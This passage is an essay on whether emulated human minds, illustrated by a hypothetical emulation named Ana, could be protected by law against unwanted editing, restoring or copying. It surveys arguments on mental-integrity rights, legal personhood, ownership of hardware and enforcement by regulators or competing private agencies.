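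A more serious complaint is that these rights are too vague. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* points out that the treaties never explain what mental integrity is, and scholars disagree about it. *On Neurorights* contrasts Ienca and Andorno's definition with that of Andrea Lavazza, who defines it as a person's mastery of her own mental states and brain data.

Ligthart finds fault with both. Nobody has mastery of their mental states, because most thoughts and desires arise involuntarily. Requiring harm would include some acts that violate no right and exclude some that do. Being told by someone you love that you are a disappointment may be devastating, but it doesn't violate your rights. Secretly passing a current through someone's brain to make him happier surely does, even though it may not harm him. Requiring a direct intervention would remove protection that people already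 have, since the European court has treated threats and defamation as attacks on psychological integrity.

Ligthart proposes a right against *significant* mental interference. He admits that this is vague too, but judges are used to vague terms. The European court has never tried to define "private life" exhaustively. Such a broad right would not outlaw ordinary conversation, because people agree to a great deal of influence when they open a newspaper or stay to hear an argument, and states may limit most rights for a good enough reason. Germany's constitutional right to develop one's personality, for example, covers feeding pigeons in the park, but towns don't all have to allow it. Judges would still consider directness and harm, but only when deciding whether an interference was justified. This version would protect Ana best, because making her devoted to a man she had no reason to trust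 is a significant interference, however pleasant it feels.

Douglas and Forsberg are more cautious. They offer moral arguments for a legal right to mental integrity but say they are "not at all convinced" that these succeed. In one example, a barista notices that a customer looks low and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee. This seems worse than slipping him an equally mild asthma drug because he is wheezing, although both interfere with his body about equally. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference. They also think Bublitz and Merkel are too quick to infer a right against invading minds from the claim that governments obviously mustn't do it. Such invasions may be wrong only because they usually do more harm than good. If that were the whole explanation, there would be little legal basis for forbidding a harmless edit.

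Douglas has since defended a moral right against mental interference in a book, *Protecting Minds*, partly by arguing that people own themselves and therefore own their minds. The company would reply that it owns the computer the emulated mind runs on.

### Ana goes to court

Ana's lawsuit would probably fail before the court considered what "significant" means. The Charter protects "everyone", and a judge would first have to decide whether that includes Ana. Anders Sandberg raised this risk in a talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* If the law treats a successful emulation as a non-person, its owner could edit it destructively without breaking any rule. Some legislators have already moved in that direction, though with other machines in mind. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an artificial intelligence as a legal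 person, and a court might well put Ana in that category. If she is property and a hacker edits her, only the company would be a victim in law.

Legislators could make emulated people legal persons, as they have done with companies. That would let them sue and own property, but it would not necessarily give them a right to mental integrity, so legislators would have to grant that as well. The Gizmodo writer's 2010 list of rights for humanlike emulations includes access to one's own source code and a right not to have it manipulated against one's will.

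Even with those rights, Ana would face laws written for people with bodies. Much of ordinary patients' protection against unwanted changes to their minds comes from rules about touching. Douglas and Forsberg quote medical law textbooks that say doctors need consent because touching a patient without permission is unlawful, even when the doctor means well. Since nobody has to touch Ana to edit her, she would have to rely almost entirely on a right to mental integrity, which for most people supplements a strong right over the body.

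Ienca and Andorno's definition also leaves out some of what a controller can do. Restoring Ana from a state saved before she heard of the promise manipulates no neural signals, so a court that read the definition literally might find no violation. A law for emulations would have to cover restoring, copying and deleting as well as editing.

Data laws could be dangerous to Ana. California's definition might not cover her, because a scanner images the structure of a preserved brain and doesn't measure its activity. If it did cover her, the rights would belong to the woman who was scanned, and an order to delete everything the company had taken from that woman's brain, like the one in Girardi's case, would kill Ana. Ienca and Andorno noticed that it is hard to separate brain data from the brain that produces it, and for Ana the two are the same file.

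Ana would also have to prove that someone had edited her, when the company may hold every saved state and log. A fairer rule would make the company produce a complete record, and let the court presume she had been edited if it couldn't. But if Ana has been edited to love her director, she won't sue. The law would need to let her sister or a public official sue for her, over her objections if necessary, and the edited Ana might reasonably question their right to speak for her.

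### Owning the machine

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, noted that anyone with access to the computer running an emulated person can edit, erase or secretly copy them. He suggested that emulations should have strict privacy protection, and that they should either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies". He also thought that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

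If Ana owned the computer she runs on, editing her without permission would violate her property rights, even in a country with no neurorights. She would still need somewhere to keep it and someone to supply power. Requiring each emulation to own its hardware would also make copying expensive, so a company that wanted a million copies of a translator would lobby hard against the rule.

Encryption could stop the operator from reading Ana's state while running her, which would make it much harder to design an edit or check that it had worked. But the operator could still restore an older copy of Ana, since that doesn't require reading her state.

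### Who would enforce it?

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that Sandberg's safeguards don't account for the people who would have to run them. He asks why we would trust regulators with so much power if we can't trust an emulation's makers with it, since regulators are the same sort of people.

Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child who will probably have a decent life. The offer is made to a man called Balthasar, who would control a device in the child's body. With it he could alter the child's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill the child, at any point in the child's life. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so the permissibility of creating it depends on how other people can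 be expected to use their power. Since real people are mostly self-interested, making emulations is acceptable only if institutions give people selfish reasons to behave well. Chomanski therefore sees protection as a matter of institutional design more than of personal ethics.

He doubts that familiar institutions would protect emulations. Governments could license the makers of emulations, much as some philosophers want to license parents, but interest groups would try to capture the licensing body. Inspectors could look for abuse, but several studies found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Research ethics committees might review the work, though nobody has good measures of how well they protect people now. Voters could in theory hold these bodies to account, but most know little about politics and might not care about emulations.

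Chomanski instead proposes protecting emulations through competition. Emulations who earn money could pay private agencies to protect them, and would switch agencies if the service was bad. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each one is a possible customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. He presents these ideas as sketches and recognizes that they wouldn't work for an emulated cat, which can't sign a contract. For animals, he suggests letting other people sue and keep part of the damages.

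His criticism of regulators is useful, but the market he describes depends on customers who know when they are being mistreated and want to leave. An edit can remove both that knowledge and that desire. A company that has made Ana devoted to its director won't lose her to a rival agency, because she will ignore the agency's offers. If Hanson is right that wages would fall almost to subsistence, she couldn't afford much protection anyway, and the company could pay the agency more than she could. An agency that inspects her mind closely enough to detect an edit may also have enough access to make one, and it would profit from a customer who never wanted to switch. His suggestion for animals might suit the edited Ana better, since an outsider could bring her case without waiting for her to complain.

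Chomanski mentions in a footnote that if the scanned person survives as the emulation, she could make a contract with an agency before the scan. That condition isn't really necessary, since people often make binding arrangements for others who will outlive them. Before the scan, Ana is a legal person with a bank account, a body and an unedited mind. She could pay an outside trustee to keep a copy of the emulation's first saved state, inspect later ones and sue if they didn't match what she had allowed. The trustee would itself be a party to the contract, so a court could hear the case even if it decided that the emulation was not a legal person.
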